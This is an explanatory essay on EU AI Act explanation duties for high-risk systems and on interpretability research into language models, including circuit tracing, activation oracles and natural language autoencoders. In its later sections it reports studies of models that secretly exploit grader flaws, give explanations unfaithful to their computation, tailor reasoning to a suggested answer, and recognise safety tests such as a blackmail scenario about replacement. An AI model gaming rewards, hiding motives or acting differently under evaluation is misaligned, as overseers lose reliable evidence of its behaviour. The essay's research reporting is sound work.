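The Act exempts such systems on the grounds that they don't materially influence the decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) therefore excludes from this exemption any software that scores or ranks the material, or merely labels it "useful" or "less useful". A company also can't get the exemption simply by adding a human reviewer. SCHUFA and Houston's school district both argued that their scores only informed somebody else's decision, but that argument would not be enough under the draft.

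A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their performance at work or their reliability. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but drawing conclusions about them from the sorting is. In the draft's example, software that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions would normally qualify for the exemption, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

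This strict rule makes sense because the company that makes the system decides for itself whether the exemption applies, and it has an interest in calling a score "preparatory". A company that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration duty for exempt systems, but the law firm Freshfields reports that it survived in a lighter form. Without registration, outsiders would find it hard to know which companies had exempted themselves.

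### Four duties

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Four of them concern opacity.

Under Article 13, the provider must make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its outputs and use them properly. The instructions must state, for example, how accurate the system is and when it may fail. Interpreting the outputs doesn't require following the computation. A radiologist who knows how often each of Transpara's risk scores meant cancer in the MASAI trial can interpret a score of 10 without knowing how the network arrived at it. The provider must also describe the system's technical means of explaining its outputs, but only "where applicable", so a system without any can still comply.

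Article 14 requires human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They need to know when the system is likely to be wrong, which they can learn from test results.

Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system from Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. Mobley never got such a notice. The notice does not include an explanation of how the system works.

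Article 86 is the only one of the four that gives the affected person a right to an explanation. Parliament added it late in the negotiations, according to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for Austria's social ministry. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

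An employer might answer that the software rated an application "low", that nobody read applications with this rating, and that the software found no tax qualification. The first two facts describe the employer's procedure, so the employer can supply them however opaque the software is. The third requires some knowledge of what affected the rating. If a large neural network produced the rating and the rating alone decided the outcome, the employer may not have this knowledge. The article doesn't specify whether "main elements of the decision" includes the reasons for the rating. Even if courts decide it does, an employer could try to meet the duty with a counterfactual or another post-hoc explanation, without anyone understanding the network's computation.

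Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, as the GDPR does for decisions based solely on automated processing. Wendehorst and Dorffner think that the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for a separate right, but that Article 86 still applies somewhat more broadly. In their view, it covers any use of a system that could materially influence the result, even if a person makes the final decision. They also argue that an employer can't avoid explaining a high-risk system by claiming to have used it only for a minor task.

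### A hiring system and a search tool

Suppose a company buys two programs built on the same language model. One rates job applications from 0 to 100. The other finds clauses in the company's contracts. Once the high-risk rules apply, the duties will be as follows:

| | Rates applications | Searches contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III | Listed under employment | Not listed |
| Article 6(3) | No exemption, because it profiles people | No exemption needed |
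| Article 13 | Provider must give accuracy and known limits | No duty |
| Article 14 | A recruiter must be able to overrule the rating | No duty |
| Article 26 | Company must notify applicants | No duty |
| Article 86 | Rejected applicants can ask for an explanation | No duty |

Nobody can follow the model's computation in either program. But an employee who gets the wrong clause can see the mistake by reading it and then search again, while a rejected applicant can't tell whether the rating was wrong.

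The search tool's status changes if the company uses it on people. In the Commission's draft examples, a program that organises CVs into a database for recruiters to search is exempt, but one that takes a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and produces a shortlist of candidates is high-risk. Many search tools fall between these two examples. If a recruiter types "tax accountant" and gets thirty CVs with the best matches first, the tool has ranked people, even if its maker calls it a database.

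### What applies now

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The stated reason was that technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready. The rest of the Act largely kept its timetable. The bans have applied since February 2025, apart from some that the amendment added. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the transparency rules in Article 50 took effect in August 2026. These rules cover uses such as chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition, but they don't require an employer to tell applicants that software has scored them.

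The effect on Article 86 is less clear. The amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 6, 13, 14 and 26. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. A rejected applicant could argue that she is entitled to an explanation now, because the article refers to systems listed in Annex III and that list already exists.

The employer can reply that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that the rule in Article 6 that makes the listed systems high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. The employer can also cite the amended Article 111(2), under which the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if the design later changes significantly. This exception refers to the whole Act, so it seems to include Article 86. The employer's case looks stronger, though only the courts can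 settle the question. Until then, applicants will mostly have to rely on the GDPR.

The same exception will limit the Act after 2027. If a vendor sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Vendors update software often, so how long their systems stay exempt will depend on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

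### For and against drawing the line by use

The best argument for regulating by use is that the harm depends on the use. The two programs in the table are equally opaque, but only one can cause someone to lose a job. A rule based on opacity would also require measuring opacity, which is difficult because the same system can be opaque to an applicant and clear to its programmer. Companies could claim their models were simple enough to escape the rule, and a simple model can still be secret, as COMPAS was.

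However, the Act covers only AI systems, and its preamble excludes programs that merely apply rules written entirely by people. A secret formula that experts designed by hand might therefore fall outside the Act, although the people it scored would be no better able to check it than an opaque AI system. The Act also gives providers little incentive to use interpretable models. A provider with a readable points table has the same basic duties as one with a neural network. Rudin proposes requiring providers to show how well an interpretable model would do the same job, but the Act does not require this.

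Cost has been the most politically effective objection. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that several scholars fear the Act's compliance duties will slow innovation and the use of AI. According to the amending regulation's preamble, the burden was also heavier than expected, but because the standards and authorities were late. That is a good reason to delay the duties, but it doesn't show that the duties themselves cost too much, and giving notice, at least, should cost little.

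Critics also have a point about vague categories. The Commission was due to publish guidelines on what counts as high-risk by February 2026, but it produced only a draft, in May. The draft devotes well over 100 pages to Annex III, and the European Commission (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding. Its examples are not always clear. It describes the exempt CV database as a "narrow procedural task" but cites the separate clause on preparatory tasks. The mistake doesn't change the result, but a small company deciding whether its search tool is exempt could use clearer guidance.

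For a rejected applicant, the most important objection is that an explanation can satisfy the law and still be useless. Suppose an employer writes, "Our software compared your application with the requirements of the job. A recruiter considered its rating along with your qualifications." This letter describes the software's role and mentions the elements of the decision, but doesn't help the applicant find a mistake. The Act's preamble says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, so a court might reject it. There is little experience with Article 86 so far, and it doesn't entitle anyone to a new decision.

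Better explanations wouldn't reveal discrimination across thousands of applications either, but other parts of the Act may help. The amendment lets companies process sensitive data, such as race or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It also lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain a system's documentation through the supervisory authorities. An equality body could use that documentation to investigate a pattern that no single applicant could see.

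### Colorado and California

In 2024, Colorado passed a law regulating "high-risk" AI, as the EU's does, but repealed it before it took effect. The replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it. The state's attorney general must finish writing the detailed rules before that date (Skadden, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026).

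Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out, but keeps strong disclosure rules. Companies must give notice before they use such a tool. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* reports that within 30 days of an adverse outcome they must also describe the decision in plain language, explain the tool's role and tell the person how to request technical details. This is better than Article 86 in one respect, because people get the explanation without asking for it.

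California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 that gave businesses already using such tools until 1 January 2027 to comply. Businesses must tell people before using a tool and, on request, explain its logic and how they used its output. People can also opt out in some cases. But the rules cover only tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. If a recruiter understands the software's rating, considers other information and has the authority to overrule the rating, the employer doesn't have to follow the rules. In Colorado, the same rating could still count as a material influence.

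## Tracing the steps inside a language model

Laws that require an explanation depend on someone being able to give one. If an employer rates applications with a large language model, even the model's developer may be unable to explain the ratings. Interpretability researchers try to recover some of the steps behind an output from the model's activations. In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, published a detailed attempt to do this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models.

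### Why one neuron can have several meanings

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts one token at a time. Its attention layers move information from one token to another. Its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each token, using units called neurons that are much like those in the digit network. The obvious way to study a model is to find out what each neuron responds to.

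There are far too many neurons for people to do this by hand, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used another language model, GPT-4, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 read passages of text alongside a neuron's activation values and wrote a short explanation, such as "words about time". It then used only the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each word, and the researchers scored how well the predictions matched the real values. They did this for all 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more, and that the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the neurons that GPT-4 explained well were not very interesting.

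GPT-4 was part of the problem, since people wrote better explanations. Many neurons also seem to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron belongs to many patterns.

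Suppose a layer with only two neurons has to represent three subjects. Legal text produces the pattern (1, 0), DNA sequences produce (0, 1), and recipes produce (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is active for legal text and recipes, and the second for DNA and recipes. Neither neuron corresponds to a single subject, although each pattern does.

### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that looks for such patterns, which researchers call features. It takes an activation x and works out a strength z for each feature in its list, setting most strengths to zero. It then multiplies each feature's pattern by its strength and adds up the results to get x̂, a rebuilt version of x. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss, which training makes as small as possible on average:

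loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the sum of all the strengths z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets how heavy it is. In the two-neuron layer, suppose that x is (3.1, 3.9) and λ is 0.1:

| Features used | Rebuilt activation | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
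| None | (0, 0) | 24.82 | 0 | 24.82 |
| Legal text at 3.1 and DNA at 3.9 | (3.1, 3.9) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Recipes at 5 | (3, 4) | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Without the penalty, the autoencoder would use the features for legal text and DNA, which together rebuild the activation perfectly. The penalty makes it use the single feature for recipes instead, despite a small error. The penalty is based on the assumption that any piece of text involves only a few of the many concepts a model can represent.

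Real autoencoders are much larger. Korznikov and colleagues trained some with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and allowed between 80 and 320 features to be active at a time. An autoencoder learns its own features during training, and researchers or another language model label them afterwards by looking at the passages where each one is most active.

### From features to a graph

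A list of active features describes one moment in a computation but not how that moment leads to the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, traced these steps using a related network called a cross-layer transcoder. It learns to produce the same outputs as the model's MLP layers instead of rebuilding an activation, again with a penalty for using many features. It can therefore replace those layers in a "replacement model" made of features instead of neurons. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

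The researchers then build an attribution graph for one prompt and one output token:

1. They run the prompt through the original model and record its activations, including its attention patterns, which determine the tokens that each token draws information from.
2. They run the prompt through the replacement model, keeping the original attention patterns fixed. Wherever the features fail to match the original MLP output, they add an "error node" to make up the difference.
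3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the weight of the connection between them.
4. They remove the features and connections that hardly affect the output.
5. They label the remaining features and group those that play a similar part.

Suppose a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and connects with weight 0.5 to a feature that makes the model output "Austin". The Texas feature contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a feature for capital cities contributes 1.2 and an error node contributes 0.3, the total input to the "Austin" feature is 3.5. The Texas feature accounts for 57% of that input, and the 9% from the error node is unexplained.

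Step 4 typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The simple diagrams Anthropic published are the researchers' summaries of these graphs.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Haiku. In one example, they gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A language model could skip the first step if its training text often mentioned Dallas and Austin together.

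The graph contains two routes from Dallas to "Austin". In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The other is a direct connection.

But a graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. After settling how to label and group the features, the researchers tested the hypothesis by changing activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku continued with something other than a capital.

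The researchers also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step is real, because Dallas was still in the prompt and only the state features had changed.

### An explanation that doesn't match the computation

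In another example, Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph shows two main parallel routes. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to calculate that the sum ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph shows no sign of this method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add in a separate way.

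Interventions mostly support the traced account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place but kept the approximate size of the sum. By the same pattern, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91, so the account is incomplete. Haiku also uses the features for adding 6 and 9 in tasks that don't look like arithmetic. One is active when Haiku predicts the year of volume 36 of a journal that began around 1960. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

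A language model can also write reasoning to fit an answer that somebody has suggested, which can do more harm than a wrong account of how it adds. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required finding a cosine and multiplying it by 5, and mentioned that a person had got 4. According to the graph, the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, its reasoning led to those instead. If a recruiter mentions doubts about a candidate when asking a language model for an assessment, the model could likewise produce reasons that fit those doubts.

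### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published only successes. They were experts with full access to the model, and many of their prompts were a single sentence.

In one of their broader tests, Ameisen and colleagues found that the largest replacement model for a small 18-layer language model, run without error nodes, chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. They used only tokens that the original had predicted correctly but without great confidence, so easy cases didn't raise the figure. In another test, they suppressed individual features and compared the effects on later features with those the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after the change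 and much worse in later layers.

The case studies probably look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers usually tried each intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. The labels they give to features can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues admit to many mistakes even with addition, where they could check every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For example, when they looked only at passages of text, they thought a feature for adding 6 and 9 was for sums ending in 5. Researchers have no such complete list of cases for checking labels such as "leadership" or "reliability".

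### Features in untrained networks

A serious objection to sparse autoencoders is that they find convincing features even in models that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of them with random weights. A language model then labelled each feature and used the label to predict where the feature was active. In many settings, the labels for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained models. Some heat maps had already failed this kind of comparison between trained and random models.

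Heap and colleagues offer a partial answer. Text has structure, and a random network preserves some of it, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a single word in a trained or a random network. In trained models, but not in the random copies, features in later layers respond to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The scores didn't reflect this difference, so a high average score is weak evidence that researchers have found a model's real concepts.

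Researchers don't know which concepts a real language model uses, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. On real language models, autoencoders with partly random features or activation patterns scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing facts in the model, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

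Anthropic's defenders can point out that the Dallas result doesn't depend on label scores, and that a network with random weights couldn't have answered the question. This is a good reply to Heap and colleagues, but only a partial one to Korznikov and colleagues, because partly random features also did well at editing. Swapping Texas for California shows that Haiku used information about the state, but not that the transcoder divided up the computation as Haiku did.

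A feature can also affect an output without being needed for it. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) found features in GPT-2 that respond to particular names in sentences where one person gives something to another. Removing one of them weakened the model's preference for the right name. But with fifteen removed at once, the model still chose the right name in 98% of test sentences, so most of what it needed must have been elsewhere in the model.

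### Simpler tools and missing parts

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported how sparse autoencoders compared with linear probes on a practical task, spotting harmful requests. A linear probe learns weights from labelled examples, then checks whether the weighted sum of the numbers in an activation passes a threshold. The probes were almost perfect, even on types of disguised request they had not seen in training. A single autoencoder feature did much worse. A combination of about twenty features worked for familiar types of request but was distinctly worse for new ones.

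The team therefore gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, but still found them useful for noticing flaws in data. For example, the team could see from the features that the harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, which a probe could have used to tell them apart. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods.

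Probes and graphs have different uses. A probe can only find what its labelled examples contain, so someone has to decide in advance what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues built their graphs partly to discover steps nobody had guessed, and they say many of their findings surprised them. But DeepMind's result still counts against using features to monitor a system, because the features had lost information that was present in the original activations.

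Some of that loss is measurable. Haiku's transcoder left a reconstruction error of 21.7%, which goes into the error nodes. These at least show where the explanation has gaps. In the published examples, the researchers could find interesting steps despite the gaps, but in other cases they could find almost nothing. When they asked Haiku for malware in a request with scrambled capitalization and spelling, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace the refusal back to the request.

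The graphs also don't show why the model attends to some parts of the text and not others. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and gave it three dates to choose from. The graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because a feature marked B as correct, but not how Haiku had identified B's date, 1945, as the right one.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, later filled part of this gap. They gave Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to a feature linked to refusing requests, which turned attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing that feature raised accuracy to 93%.

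### The method in late 2026

Other researchers have made graphs easier to produce. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library for building cross-layer transcoders and graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a version of Google's Gemma 3 that handles images and text. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group the features, the slowest manual step. Its tests cover one model and a small set of tasks, and its grouping method does not account for how the features influence one another.

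Two leading interpretability teams have changed direction. In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also shifted, from trying to understand models fully to safety work expected to produce results within 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what models compute. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

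Anthropic's newer tools are designed to give less detail. The Jacobian lens lists words for the concepts a model represents at a middle layer, and *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes a version that picks out intermediate steps more reliably. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences.

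Researchers at the startup Goodfire think the field gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who had the original idea for OpenAI's neuron-labelling project, now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in early image networks. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in one such network were easy to interpret, but 99–100% are in a version with later design improvements and the same size and training data. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in language models are also "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable".

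If they are right, researchers could study a model directly, without a replacement model and its errors. But Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and The Information calls the research controversial in its headline, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Ameisen and colleagues had also compared features with neurons in 2025, and features did clearly better on all their measures, even when they counted only the neurons' stronger activations.

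### What a trace would give a rejected applicant

Suppose an employer's language model rates a job application "low", and the model's developer agrees to trace the rating. In a good case, the graph might show that features for a gap in employment contributed to the word "low". The developer could then suppress those features and see whether the rating changed. This would be much better evidence than the reasons the model gives when asked, as the addition example shows.

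A trace might also uncover a criterion that nobody had disclosed, such as an applicant's age or sex, which a hiring model had inferred from other details. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in an automated grader and not to disclose this. A feature for these flaws was active in all 100 short chat prompts they tried. One resulting habit was adding a verse about the poem the model had just written. Suppressing the feature and related ones cut the probability of this habit from about 48% to 12%. But Lindsey and colleagues already knew that the model had a hidden goal and what it was.

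If the applicant already suspects that the employment gap affected the decision, the employer can remove the gap from the application and run the model again, which is easier than tracing. This gives a counterfactual like those the CJEU suggested for credit scores. A trace is most useful when nobody knows which detail to change.

But it would often fail. A job application is much longer than the question about Dallas, and rating it depends heavily on which parts the model attends to, and the graphs don't explain that. Finding no sign of age or sex in a graph would not clear the employer, because the relevant step could be in an error node. Lindsey and colleagues likewise think that a safety check that finds no problem should change anyone's mind only slightly.

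Time is another obstacle. A trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, plus time for the tests, so tracing the decisions on 1,000 rejected applicants would take at least 1,000 hours. Automatic labelling may reduce this. The employer would usually also need the developer's help, because a company that rents a model over the internet normally can't see its activations.

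The applicant couldn't do much with the graph itself either. Someone would have to summarise its hundreds of nodes, and the applicant would have to trust the summary. Even an accurate summary would have the usual limits of explaining a single decision. For example, it would not show whether an employment gap is a good reason to reject an accountant.

A person refused a loan would face the same difficulties if the lender used a language model, but a lender can avoid them by using a points table like SCHUFA's instead.

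## Using language models to put another model's internal states into words

A trained researcher needs an hour or two to understand one attribution graph and must then explain it in plain English. Newer methods give both tasks to a language model, which takes in another model's activations and writes down what they contain. The text is readable without special training, but the model that writes it is itself a large neural network that nobody fully understands.

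### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for four models, including Claude Haiku 3.5. Each oracle is a copy of the model it examines, with some extra training. Its input is a question plus a few placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, after the oracle's second layer, a program adds an activation v from the other model to the oracle's own activation h:

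new h = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 20), its direction is (0, 1), so the new activation is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The scaling keeps a very large v from outweighing the oracle's own activation.

The training used about a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Source of the activations | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | A chat in which the model has been told to behave in a certain way, such as like a pirate | What is the assistant's tone? |
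| Yes-or-no questions | A short text, such as a film review | Is this sentiment positive? |
| Missing words | Any text | Which tokens came just before this? |

The researchers could grade every answer because the correct one was in the instruction, the labels of an existing data set or the text itself.

They then gave the oracles a harder test, asking about information that appeared nowhere in the text. Other researchers had trained 20 copies of a Google model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In a second test, involving a hidden instruction in code, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. In a third, the researchers taught models facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the models only a name and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food,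 sport and so on. The oracles for the three open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, and the one for Haiku 35%.

The oracles extract some information from the activations, but they are usually wrong on the hardest questions. Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle will often give an answer even when it has little evidence, because it was not trained to express doubt. A simpler method that used only prompts did better than the oracle on one of three tests involving secrets.

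### From activation to text and back

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and nobody knows everything an activation contains. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that needs no such answers, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). It uses two altered copies of the model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, and trains them like this:

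1. A program runs some text through the original model and records an activation h, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The verbaliser receives h in place of a word and writes a description of it, four or five short passages long.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces ĥ, its estimate of the original activation.
4. The program measures the squared difference between h and ĥ. It adjusts the reconstructor to make this smaller and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that led to small differences.

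A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds activations, but from a list of features that somebody has to label afterwards. Here the description itself is the only thing that passes between the two halves. The loss is the average squared difference:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

To make the loss easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the loss from always guessing h̄, the average activation. They call the result the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

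FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²)/(average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

An FVE of 1 means perfect rebuilding, and 0 means the descriptions are no more use than guessing the average. Suppose there are only two activations, (4, 0) for a legal text and (0, 4) for a recipe:

| | Legal text | Recipe | Loss | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the average | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 8 | 0 |
| Rebuilt early in training | (2.4, 1.6) | (1.6, 2.4) | 5.12 | 0.36 |
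| Rebuilt at the end | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 2 | 0.75 |

The real figures are similar. When the researchers started with plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. So they had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would probably be representing at the end of each, then trained both copies on these summaries. That first stage gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

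The loss doesn't require readable English, so a verbaliser could in principle learn a code that only its reconstructor can decode. To discourage this, the researchers added a penalty for drifting too far from the style of the first stage. They also paraphrased, shuffled and translated the finished descriptions into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

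### Rabbits, Russian and a hidden motive

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with the rhyming line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit.

To test this, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added a scaled version of the difference to Opus's real activation at the line break. When they made the change strong enough, Opus stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

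Adding "mouse" to an activation might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, so the researchers ran another experiment. They asked Opus for an odd number but included a line of code that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. When they edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty instead, it gave odd numbers more often, though the edit included neither "odd" nor any number. However, the setting was fragile, and the original behaviour didn't seem to appear in the public version of the model.

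The most convincing example involved a real fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the user's message mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This made them suspect the training data. They searched it and found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

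The researchers also tested whether an NLA could uncover a model's hidden motive. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploits flaws in an automated grader, like the model Lindsey and colleagues had studied with features. It has dozens of strange habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and an AI agent had to find the one motive behind them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

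That is a large improvement, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. It also had help that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack, because the researchers trained this NLA on a layer where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for the grader's flaws. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer included individual habits but never the motive.

### Models that recognise tests

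Before releasing a model, Anthropic puts it in invented situations to see whether it does anything harmful. In one of them, the model learns that the engineer who is going to replace it is having an affair, and it could use this to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him in one run, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

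To see how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. Another language model then checked the descriptions for signs that Opus had taken the situation for a test. If a single description out of the 50 contained such a sign, the whole conversation counted. Anthropic reports these results:

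| Conversations | With signs of recognising a test |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems | 26% |
| A test of whether the model does damage while coding, such as deleting important files | 16% |
| Real conversations, from users who had agreed to share them for training | under 1% |

In the destructive coding test, the model never wrote that it suspected it was being tested. On SWE-bench Verified, the NLA's descriptions sometimes included the benchmark's name.

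This matters for every argument that a good record is enough. Computational reliabilism, for example, counts test results as evidence that a program will keep being right in use, which assumes that the program works the same way in tests and in use. Suppose a model deletes important files in 2% of coding tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised none of 1,000 tests, its developer would see about 20 deletions. If it recognises 160 of them, the developer will see about 17, which is close enough. If it recognises 950, the developer will see about one and conclude that the model is very safe. Running more tests of the same kind won't help, because the model will recognise most of those too.

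The MASAI trial of mammogram software avoided this problem because it tested the software on real women at their ordinary screenings. A developer can't do this with a blackmail scenario, because someone has to invent the scenario.

The figures count signs that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested. They don't measure whether this changed what the model did, so they don't prove that it behaves better in tests than in use. A programmer may recognise an exam question and still solve it in the usual way.

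It is also uncertain what the signs mean. The researchers could not look up what the model "really" took the situation to be, so they checked whether the signs became more or less common when they should:

- The signs were more common in most kinds of test than in real use.
- When the researchers added a pattern of activations linked to being tested, the signs became more common. When they subtracted it, the signs became rarer.
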